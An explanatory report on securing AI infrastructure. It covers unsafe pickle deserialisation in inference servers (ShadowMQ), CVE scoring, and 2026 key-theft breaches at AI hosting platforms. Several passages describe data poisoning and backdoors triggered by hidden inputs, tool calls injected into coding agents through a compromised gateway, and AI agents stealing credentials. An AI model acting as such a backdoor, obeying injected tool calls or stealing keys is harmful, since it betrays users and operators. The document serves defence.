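# Securing AI infrastructure against unauthorised access

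## What an AI system's infrastructure contains and who tries to get in

AI infrastructure is the machines, programs and files an organisation uses to train an AI model, store it and run it for users. Securing that infrastructure means preventing anyone without permission from reading, changing or running it. Much of this is routine work for any IT department, such as installing updates, protecting passwords and reading logs. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), starts from the position that whatever applies to new software, systems or datasets still applies to AI. NCSC-NZ shares the guide with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which revised it in March, and the agencies of six other countries.

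Many organisations own such infrastructure without having planned to. Techzine's *Wiz*, an article on a 2026 study by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that at least 90% of cloud environments run their own AI software. Among organisations that host models themselves, 68% got at least some of those models inside another supplier's software, and 18% got all of them that way.

### From training data to the user

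Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and sells access to it. The company first gathers training data from web pages, licensed archives and perhaps its own records. Developers often keep all of this data in one place so that the training software can read it efficiently. Researchers and data engineers have access to it, and outside suppliers control part of what goes in. An intruder who copies the data gets any personal or commercial secrets it contains. But much of it comes from public sources or commercial brokers, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) points out in a study of model theft, so a rival could often collect the same text without breaking in. Changing the data may be worth more to an intruder than copying it. Planting material in the data, known as data poisoning, can make the finished model less accurate, or make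 it misbehave only when the input contains a particular feature. The planted material is hard to spot in a collection too large for anyone to read.

The data then goes to a training cluster, a large number of graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once) wired together. The cluster also holds the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved in case of a crash. Researchers submit jobs to the cluster, engineers maintain it, and if the company rents the machines, the provider's staff may have some access. An intruder here can use the computing time, alter the model during training, or steal the training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of stolen methods with that of a stolen model. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, while a stolen method can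 improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build any. Some methods can be explained in a short conversation, so technical barriers alone cannot stop them from leaking.

Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in files that can reach terabytes. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids this expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

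The size of a model's files helps the owner protect them, because an unusual transfer is easier to notice. It also helps that few people need to read the files whole, since most uses of a model require only its answers. Even so, access controls sometimes fail. Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies in 2025 and found that 65% had leaked working secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, on the code-sharing site GitHub. One company's leaked tokens gave access to about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025).

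A model file can also endanger the machine that opens it. Some formats package code with the weights, and that code runs when the file loads. NCSC-NZ recommends formats that hold weights but no executable code, and finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

To answer prompts (the text or other input that a user or program sends), the company runs an inference server, which is software such as vLLM or SGLang that loads the weights into memory and returns answers. An intruder could want the weights, other people's prompts or the machine's expensive computing time. The operator's engineers have access because of their jobs. Customers can send prompts to the server, and so can anyone on the internet if the machine is badly configured. If a flaw in the software allows remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run their own program on the machine, the intruder may get the weights,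 the prompts and the computing time.

A platform that hosts models for many customers also needs to keep each customer's models and data separate. Wiz researchers uploaded malicious models to three such platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They then escaped from their containers, the software partitions that separate customers, and reached other customers' models and data (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). The platforms fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

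Many prompts reach the server through an AI gateway, a program or service such as LiteLLM that forwards prompts to several model providers. The gateway needs API keys, secret strings that providers use to recognise an account and bill its owner. Its administrators can access the keys and often the prompts. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* explains that attackers look for gateways because one break-in may give them access to accounts at several providers. Hosting platforms also hold customers' keys, usually in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads as it runs. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites Wiz's count of at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents in October and early November 2026.

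A user's prompt may contain a contract, a patient's history, or source code with a password still in it. On its way to the model, the prompt can cross the systems of several organisations, and any of them may keep a copy. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an experiment in which researchers at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and later saw strangers trying some of those secrets.

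### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the harm an intruder does by whether it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced with its partners, aims to protect all three in AI systems.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. A thief who downloads a company's private weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can change something without permission. An intruder breaches it by planting a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in a prompt. Availability means that the rightful users get the service when they need it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a case in which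 an attacker resold a company's access to AI models and the buyers used up the company's quotas.

A model's integrity is hard to check because nobody can look through billions of weights and see which ones an intruder has altered, the way a programmer can read a changed line of code. The standard precaution is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If it matches the one the publisher gives, the file has not changed since publication. A hash cannot reveal earlier tampering, so NCSC-NZ also advises testing the model's behaviour repeatedly. Those tests can easily miss a backdoor if the tester does not know what triggers it.

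The properties also conflict with each other. A company could protect its weights very well by keeping them on a machine with no network connection, but then it couldn't sell online access to the model. RAND treats the need to serve customers online as a basic constraint on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. How well it works for AI depends on whether the data is being stored on a disk, sent over a network or used in a calculation.

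Encryption at rest protects model weights when someone steals the drive without the key. It gives less protection against an intruder who has logged in to the running server, because the server holds the key and decrypts the file for any program with permission to open it.

Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses the network. The usual protocol is TLS, which also protects ordinary web pages and secures each connection separately. When a prompt passes through an AI gateway, the gateway typically decrypts it, selects its destination, and encrypts it again for the provider, so whoever runs the gateway can read all of the text. Eavesdroppers on the network cannot read it, but they can see how much data passes and when.

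Data is hardest to keep encrypted while a processor is calculating with it. A language model works by multiplying numbers that represent the prompt by its weights and adding up the products, billions of times over, and an ordinary processor needs the real numbers to do this. Suppose a weight is 3 and a prompt value is 5, so their product is 15. If the owner hides them by adding the secret numbers 41 and 87, the processor multiplies 44 by 92 and gets 4,048. Knowing 41 and 87 is not enough to recover 15 from 4,048, because the result also includes 3 × 87 and 41 × 5, which nobody can subtract without already knowing the 3 and the 5. Everyday ciphers scramble data far more thoroughly, and arithmetic on their output gives meaningless results.

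The server decrypts the weights and the prompt to run the model, and both stay readable in memory during the computation. Anyone with full control of the machine, whether an intruder or the company that rents it out, can in principle copy them.

There are ways round this, but each has a drawback. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. The data is still unencrypted inside it, so the user has to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption uses ciphers that allow calculation on encrypted data. In secure multi-party computation, several parties work out a result together without showing each other their inputs. These last two methods need far more computation or communication than an ordinary calculation.

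### Prevention, detection and audit

Prevention keeps intruders out, or away from anything valuable once they are in. It includes encryption, software updates and limiting each account to the permissions it needs. Detection means noticing intruders that prevention failed to stop, by watching logs, network traffic and the behaviour of machines. An audit, preferably by someone independent, checks whether prevention and detection exist and work as the organisation claims.

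For a weight file, prevention might mean letting only a few accounts read it, and detection might mean an alarm that goes off when an unusual amount of data leaves the network. An auditor would check who actually has access and whether anyone responds to the alarm. An audit does not stop attacks by itself. It mainly helps outsiders, such as customers and regulators, who have no other way to check a company's claims. NCSC-NZ therefore suggests that customers include a right to audit in their contracts with AI suppliers.

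The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its general cybersecurity framework more finely, into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A draft that SiliconANGLE (2025) describes applies the same six functions to AI. NIST divides the draft's subject into securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

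### Who tries to get in

Criminals seeking money can now steal API keys for AI models. For years they have used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, which costs the victim money slowly, whereas a stolen key can run up large charges within hours. Mandiant, Google's security firm, found bills of up to $1 million in 2026. Help Net Security describes Jet Night, an underground service that sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price gap that only stolen keys could make the business profitable.

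Attackers' other source of income is extortion. In one break-in at a medical organisation, attackers took drug research, AI research data and a model developed in-house, then threatened to publish the material unless the organisation paid. Google's threat report of September 2026 describes the case, and @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* summarises the report in Japanese.

Competitors want the model's abilities and may be able to get them without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This is a standard research technique, but providers forbid rivals to use it on their models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun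 and Z.AI of doing so since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026.

Insiders already have access, so many preventive measures do nothing to stop them. Some act out of a grievance, and others act for an outsider who has bribed them, blackmailed them or placed them in the job. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

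States want military and economic advantage, and can spend far more than any criminal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a five-step scale of attackers. The lowest step is one person with a few days and $1,000, and the highest is 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a major power. Insiders share the middle step with criminal groups of about ten professionals, because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The line between states and competitors is not always clear. The American agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, but that does not mean it ordered them.

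Some intruders are now autonomous AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent's aim depends on its assigned task, which is often theft. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal's group of agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Between October and mid-November, Amazon watched other agents on its decoy servers look for exposed AI applications, extract keys and test them, although it could not verify every success the agents recorded. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a test.

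### Which of these problems are new

How much of this is specific to AI, rather than common to all online services, is an open question. A reasonable test is whether the usual remedy still works. By that test, most hardware risks do not seem new, since NCSC-NZ finds that they largely mirror those of conventional systems and recommends using existing processes to address them. Four other problems seem more likely to be new.

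One difference is that an AI system concentrates so much value in something a thief can copy and use immediately. But software companies have valuable source code and film studios have unreleased films, so AI systems may differ only in how much the stolen material is worth.

Untrusted model files may also give attackers a way in, because users download them as data but their computers may run them as programs. Office documents with hidden macros caused the same problem long before. The hiding place may be different, since attackers can scatter pieces of malware across the model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

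An AI system's infrastructure also holds prompts that contain customers' secrets. E-mail and storage companies hold secrets too, but they can often store a file without reading it, while an ordinary inference server needs the prompt in readable form to answer it.

Finally, a competitor can buy a model's answers and use them to train a copy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the American agencies advise providers to look for accounts that run day and night, and to give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or a weaker model without telling them. Honest customers mistaken for copiers would also get this worse service.

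## Finding flaws in inference servers: the ShadowMQ vulnerabilities

Most organisations that run an inference server install an open-source one instead of writing their own, so a mistake in a popular project can expose many of them. In November 2025 Oligo Security reported nearly the same mistake in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects, and named it ShadowMQ. Each program accepted network messages without checking who had sent them, then read them with a Python tool that can run code contained in a message. Anyone who could reach the right network port could therefore run their own code on a machine that held models and customers' prompts.

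### Why reading a message can run code

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so an inference server often divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes constantly exchange data. To send an object in its memory, such as a list of waiting requests, a process turns it into a sequence of bytes (serialisation), and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes (deserialisation).

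Some formats, such as JSON, can only describe data. JSON has text, numbers, true/false values, lists and named fields, but no way to tell the receiver to do anything. Pickle, the format built into Python, can store almost any Python object, including types that a programmer has invented, so a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as its data. Python carries out those instructions while it loads the pickle, as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains in a March 2026 notice. A hostile sender can write instructions that start a program of their choice, and that program will have run before the receiver can inspect the object.

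Pickle is a reasonable way to pass data between processes that trust each other, and the developers of inference servers seem to have assumed that theirs did. Their servers sent messages through ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. ZeroMQ requires no password unless the developer sets one up, and these developers did not, probably because they regarded the messages as internal traffic on a private network. vLLM's maintainers stated this assumption in GitHub's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), where they advise anyone using the affected configuration to keep it on a secure network.

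A private network does not protect software that also accepts connections from outside. One SGLang component did so by default, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). Oligo searched the internet for the greeting that opens a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of reachable sockets, the points where a program receives network messages. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but many other programs use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

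### How the flaw spread and who fixed it

Oligo first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. It reported the flaw on 24 September, and Meta released a fixed version on 10 October, according to The Hacker News. Oligo then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research project at Microsoft.

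The developers of some of these projects had copied the faulty code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it is "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo blames copying for the whole pattern, but it documents no copying between Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM and the other projects. The developers of those two may have independently chosen the same convenient function.

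When code is copied between projects, a fix to the original doesn't automatically reach the copies, so each project has to fix its own. If the projects use a shared library instead, its maintainers can correct the flaw once and everyone gets the correction with the next update. vLLM's maintainers published their advisory in May 2025, and six months later SGLang still had only a partial fix.

| Project | CVE | What the maintainers did | What remained |
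|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41 | No known remainder |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine the default | The flaw in the old engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender in version 0.18.2 | Dependence on a secret key |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack in version 25.6 | No known remainder |
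| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Made incomplete fixes | More flaws of the same kind in 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None in Oligo's report | Nothing by November 2025 | The original flaw |

Meta's and Modular's fixes were the most thorough because they removed pickle from the affected components. Modular replaced it with msgpack, a compact format that describes data much as JSON does. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but anyone who obtains it can still run code as long as the receiver unpickles messages.

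Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News (2025) lists it as addressed but not fixed. The maintainers wrote that they had decided not to fix it, which would have required extensive changes to an engine that was already off by default. The flaw affects only installations that split a model across several machines, a setup the maintainers did not expect to be common. One copy of the advisory on GitHub lists 0.10.0 as the patched version.

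More deserialisation flaws came to light in SGLang in 2026, after its earlier incomplete fixes. In March CERT/CC announced two more cases of pickle behind an open ZeroMQ socket, along with a third pickle flaw in a script for replaying crash records. Orca Security had found them during an audit of serving frameworks, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. In May CERT/CC published two further deserialisation flaws, which had no patch and to which the maintainers had not responded. Another followed in July, in a component that keeps backups of parts of a model. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) records that the maintainers had by then started to move the code to msgpack, but that pickle was still the default.

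### Why a model file counts as untrusted code

Many of the model files mentioned earlier that can run code when they load also use pickle. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, traditionally saves models in files based on pickle. Unless the loading program restricts it, code in these files runs with all the permissions of the person who opens them.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a grid of numbers) in the model. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions, so loading it only copies numbers into memory.

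Several other dangers remain. The weights can still contain a backdoor. A model also usually comes with other files, such as settings, text templates and sometimes Python code, which safetensors does not make safe. The program that reads the weights file can have bugs too, as two flaws from 2026 show for GGUF, another format that stores weights without pickle.

The first involves the chat template, which tells the software how to format a conversation as the single text the model expects. Developers write these templates in Jinja2, a small language that can reach the rest of Python unless the program sandboxes it. SGLang didn't sandbox it in the code that ranks documents by relevance, so a template inside a downloaded model could run code on the server (CVE-2026-5760). CERT/CC recommended Jinja2's sandboxed mode. The maintainers had not replied when it published its notice in April, but they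 evidently fixed the flaw later, since Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) points out that llama_cpp_python had made the same mistake in 2024 and vLLM in 2025.

The second flaw was in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its loader did not check the sizes declared in a GGUF file against the file's actual length. If the file was too short, Ollama read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory, which could contain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations (CVE-2026-7482). The attack does not require running hostile code. According to The Hacker News, the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but many operators use a documented setting that opens it to the network, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). Ollama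 has no login of its own. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. A safetensors header also declares sizes, so a loader for that format could have the same flaw if it does not check them.

It is sensible to treat a downloaded model like a program from a stranger. Besides choosing a file format that cannot contain code, that means keeping the loader up to date and first opening the model on an isolated machine that holds no keys.

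### Assessing a system step by step

Vulnerability assessment means routinely checking an organisation's own systems for flaws and repairing them. It starts with an inventory of the software in use, its versions and the networks that can reach it. AI tools can be hard to inventory. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* warns that LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier, comes inside many other AI products, so it may be running where nobody deliberately installed it. An inventory would have shown a company which of its machines ran vLLM and SGLang, but not that one contained code from the other, because inventories list packages rather than copied files.

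A vulnerability scanner compares installed versions with public lists of CVEs. After October 2024 it could have found old copies of Llama Stack, but it could not have found the vLLM flaw until May 2025, when that flaw got its CVE. It would have missed Sarathi-Serve altogether. Such a scanner can also raise false alarms. For example, GitHub's advisory covers vLLM versions from 0.5.2 onwards, although versions from 0.8.0 use the safe engine by default. A scan that tries every network port from outside could have found the exposed sockets without any CVE.

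Code review can find flaws that nobody has catalogued. For ShadowMQ, a reviewer could search for the function that receives and unpickles a message, then work out who can send one. A missing permission check is harder to find because there is no suspicious line to search for. The reviewer must go through a list of every administrative function and confirm that each contains a check.

In LiteLLM, an ordinary user could change the gateway's central configuration because the function responsible never checked whether the user was an administrator (CVE-2026-35029). The user could then read files, take over administrators' accounts and run code. Version 1.83.0 added the check, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) notes that no change of settings could substitute for it. In October 2026, the security company Check Point described this flaw and another, CVE-2026-59823, which let a user divert the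 gateway's requests, and the provider keys in them, to an outside server. Version 1.83.9 fixed the second flaw on 17 April, according to Clubic's *LiteLLM*.

A penetration test, in which people try to break in with the owner's permission, would probably have found the missing check quickly. The testers would log in with the account that has the fewest permissions and try the administrators' functions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point advises companies to run this kind of practical permissions test and to include AI gateways in their regular penetration tests.

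Such tests are also good at finding flaws that become serious only in combination. *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* (Jackson, 2025) describes three flaws that Wiz discovered in NVIDIA's Triton inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and another function gave access to that area without checking whether it belonged to the user. Together, the flaws could give an outsider control of the server. NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07.

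### Scoring, patching and retesting

The organisation then has to decide what to repair first. The usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the base score has two parts:

- Exploitability covers where the attacker has to be (anywhere on the network, on a neighbouring network, or already on the machine), how complicated the attack is, what kind of account it needs, and whether it depends on a user's action.
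- Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of these parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For the Modular flaw, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) gives 5.9 for impact and 2.5 for exploitability, for a score of 8.4. This assumes the attacker is already on the machine. If the attacker could be anywhere on the network and all else stayed the same, exploitability would rise to 3.9 and the score to 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives that same score to one of the SGLang flaws of March 2026, which also combined pickle with an open socket.

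A score therefore depends heavily on how the scorer expects the software to be used. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists the vLLM flaw at 8.0, on the assumption that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and has a low-level account. Meta gave the Llama Stack flaw 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. CVSS base scores also don't reflect what a particular machine contains. The LiteLLM flaw that could expose a company's provider keys scored only 5.3, or medium, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, so an organisation that fixes only high-scoring flaws would have left it unfixed.

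Operators usually patch a flaw by installing the corrected version. When there isn't one, as with SGLang in May 2026, they can block network access to the vulnerable part or turn the feature off. Stolen keys still work after a patch until someone cancels them, so Check Point advises replacing the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway if an intruder may have reached it before the update.

The last step is to test again, both to confirm the fix and to look for the same mistake elsewhere. This step would have helped SGLang most, because its maintainers fixed individual sockets while pickle remained in other components. LiteLLM had a similar problem. After CVE-2026-35029 was fixed, two other functions still didn't check the user's role, and any account holder could use them to run commands on the server. The maintainers corrected this in version 1.83.7. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability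 under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that by June attackers were exploiting the flaw on systems without the update.

### How long defenders have

In April 2026 someone tried to exploit a new flaw in LMDeploy, an inference toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, less than 13 hours after its disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026). The figure comes from the security company Sysdig. According to its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), GitHub added the flaw to its main list of advisories at 15:04 UTC on 21 April, and the first attempt came at 03:35 the next morning.

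However, LMDeploy had published an advisory on its GitHub page on the afternoon of 18 April, which makes the interval about three and a half days. Sysdig counts from a later point because there is no simple way to search the advisories of individual projects. That is reasonable for measuring how fast attackers react to the main list, but an attacker who was watching LMDeploy had longer to prepare.

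The flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make network requests on their behalf. LMDeploy let users ask about an image by giving its web address, and it fetched the image without checking whether the address belonged to an internal network. The attacker spent eight minutes looking for cloud credentials, databases and administrative functions. The target was a decoy that Sysdig had set up, so the case shows how soon an attack came but not whether anyone lost data. Sysdig, which sells detection software, has seen similarly fast attacks on other AI tools over six months, but it gives no average for the industry.

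Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concludes that the attacker worked from the advisory. It argues that language models are shortening the time between advisory and attack, because an advisory that names the faulty function and shows the missing check is practically a prompt for writing an exploit. This is plausible, but Sysdig presents no evidence that this attacker used a model.

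Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they then have to repair them. ITPro reports, in a news item alongside its article *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, that Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to deal with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. An attacker needs one working exploit, whereas a large organisation has to test and install updates on every affected machine. CISA gave American federal agencies two weeks to deal with the exploited LiteLLM flaw, which is quick for a government but far longer than 12 hours.

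Organisations therefore need protection that works before the patch arrives. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers connect only to the storage for their models and logs. It also recommends a setting on Amazon's cloud that requires programs to present a session token before they can fetch credentials. The attacker could not have obtained that token through LMDeploy's flaw, so the setting would have protected the credentials even on an unpatched server.

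### Old errors in new software

Check Point describes its two LiteLLM findings as "well understood classes of security error", and the other cases also fit that description. Programmers have known for years about unsafe deserialisation, missing permission checks, reads past the end of a buffer and templates without a sandbox. Each has a standard remedy, which worked where maintainers applied it throughout the code.

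The claim that AI serving is a new problem is stronger when it concerns what an intruder gains. According to Sysdig, GPU servers often have broad permissions in a company's cloud account because they need to read models and training data. In Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, researchers also used a compromised gateway to insert tool calls, which are requests to carry out an action, into the traffic of AI agents such as Claude Code. Any intermediary that can alter traffic is dangerous, but these agents are built to act on the replies they receive, so a break-in at the gateway could spread to the computers of the programmers who use them.

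These consequences are a reason to assess AI servers earlier and more often, but not to use a different method. Sysdig finds that teams often deploy model-serving software outside the standard security review, so the usual checks may never happen. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Wiz found that nearly one in ten publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key.

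## Stolen keys: the 2026 break-ins at AI hosting platforms

An intruder with a valid key can get in without exploiting a software flaw. In October 2026 attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and took customers' keys and data. More than a dozen similar platforms reported incidents around the same time. In several cases the attackers wanted keys to AI models, which they could use or resell while the victim paid the bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

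### The two Fireworks breaches

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables that customers' evaluation jobs used. Fireworks initially found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, datasets or prompts. It later revised this finding, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports. The intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, from a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks hired investigators from Palo Alto Networks, who blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money, according to Greig's (2026) *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

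The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run a program of their own. Fireworks noticed the same day, but the attackers had already reached billing records, datasets and model weights, according to Inc. Russia. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

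Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had been sending users' chats with its AI assistant to Fireworks for classification. It heard about the breach on 2 November, when only synthetic test data seemed to be involved, and cut its connection the next morning. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, published by UA.News, reports that Notion did not have a confirmed list of the stolen data until 8 November. The list included real chats, most with no author's name or workspace number attached, but they contained everything the users had typed, including any passwords or keys. Notion says the breach affected less than 1% of workspaces. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 1% of users, which is not equivalent because a workspace can have many users.

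Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that the attackers took personal data such as addresses and driving licence numbers. In its letter, Uber attributes the theft to login credentials stolen from a supplier's employee. That sounds more like the first breach, although Inc. Russia links the theft to the second.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said on 13 November that the attacker had obtained an access key the company had given to Fireworks, then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension for the editor. The extension was a tampered version of Claude Code, and Cursor estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users, according to Infobae.

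Fireworks has described its repairs in general terms. It is revoking compromised credentials, has closed known critical vulnerabilities, and is strengthening its systems with Palo Alto Networks' help. It also warned customers that deleting a key from its platform does not cancel it. The customer has to revoke the key with the provider that issued it.

### The other platforms

Wiz published a list of nine platforms on 30 October and had added five more by early November, for a total of 14. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* puts the total at 15. Wiz found no vulnerability common to all the cases and too little evidence to blame a single group. Three companies on the list, Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had taken part.

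Companies outside AI also had many breaches in October. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported large increases in breaches. The attacks on AI platforms may therefore partly reflect a general rise in hacking, which the firms attribute to AI tools.

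Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, published one of the more detailed accounts. On 20 October an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' software and took a credential from them. Railway meant this credential for tasks such as uploading finished software, but an internal workflow system also accepted it. In that system the attacker found a copy of Railway's source code, which contained a configuration mistake that let the attacker obtain temporary cloud credentials. Those credentials gave access to a database of customers' encrypted environment variables and to the means of decrypting them (TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes the whole sequence).

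The attacker searched the database for variables with names that matched AI providers' keys. Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and that the thieves or their customers ran up $740,000 in charges. Amazon and Google have begun to refund the victims, but OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, is enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover any charges the providers do not refund.

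Infobae gives the fullest account of what happens to a key after it is stolen, based on two keys that Wiz traced from one of the platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes by sending a single request from a home internet address that was also being used to test other organisations' keys.

The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. About 90% of them succeeded. The second key, which had restrictions on its use, turned up after seven days in what looked like a reseller's pool. About 1.7 million calls came from a single address there in 13 hours, or about 36 a second, and more than a million succeeded. Wiz estimates the combined cost at over $100,000 at list prices.

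In both cases, the owner had several days to cancel the key between the first test and the expensive use. Two keys are too few to show whether this is typical.

### Why a key to a model sells so quickly

A stolen API key is usually easier to exploit than a stolen password. Someone who buys a password may also need a code from the owner's phone, and then has to find something in the account worth money. API keys are made for programs, which can't retrieve a code from a phone, so the provider normally accepts any request that carries the key. The thief also doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen files, because the model's answers are themselves valuable.

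Resellers can sell access to a stolen key without showing it to the buyer. They run a proxy, a server that attaches the key to customers' prompts and forwards them to the provider. One key can serve many customers, and the reseller can switch to another if the owner cancels it. Proxies also spread their traffic over many keys so that no owner's bill rises enough to alarm them. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone.

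By 2026 the thieves and the resellers were often different people. Google's researchers call the reselling services LLM Mixers. One of these is Jet Night, the subscription service mentioned earlier. According to Help Net Security, one of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. That is almost $2 a call, while the calls on Wiz's two keys cost a few cents each. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that another marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

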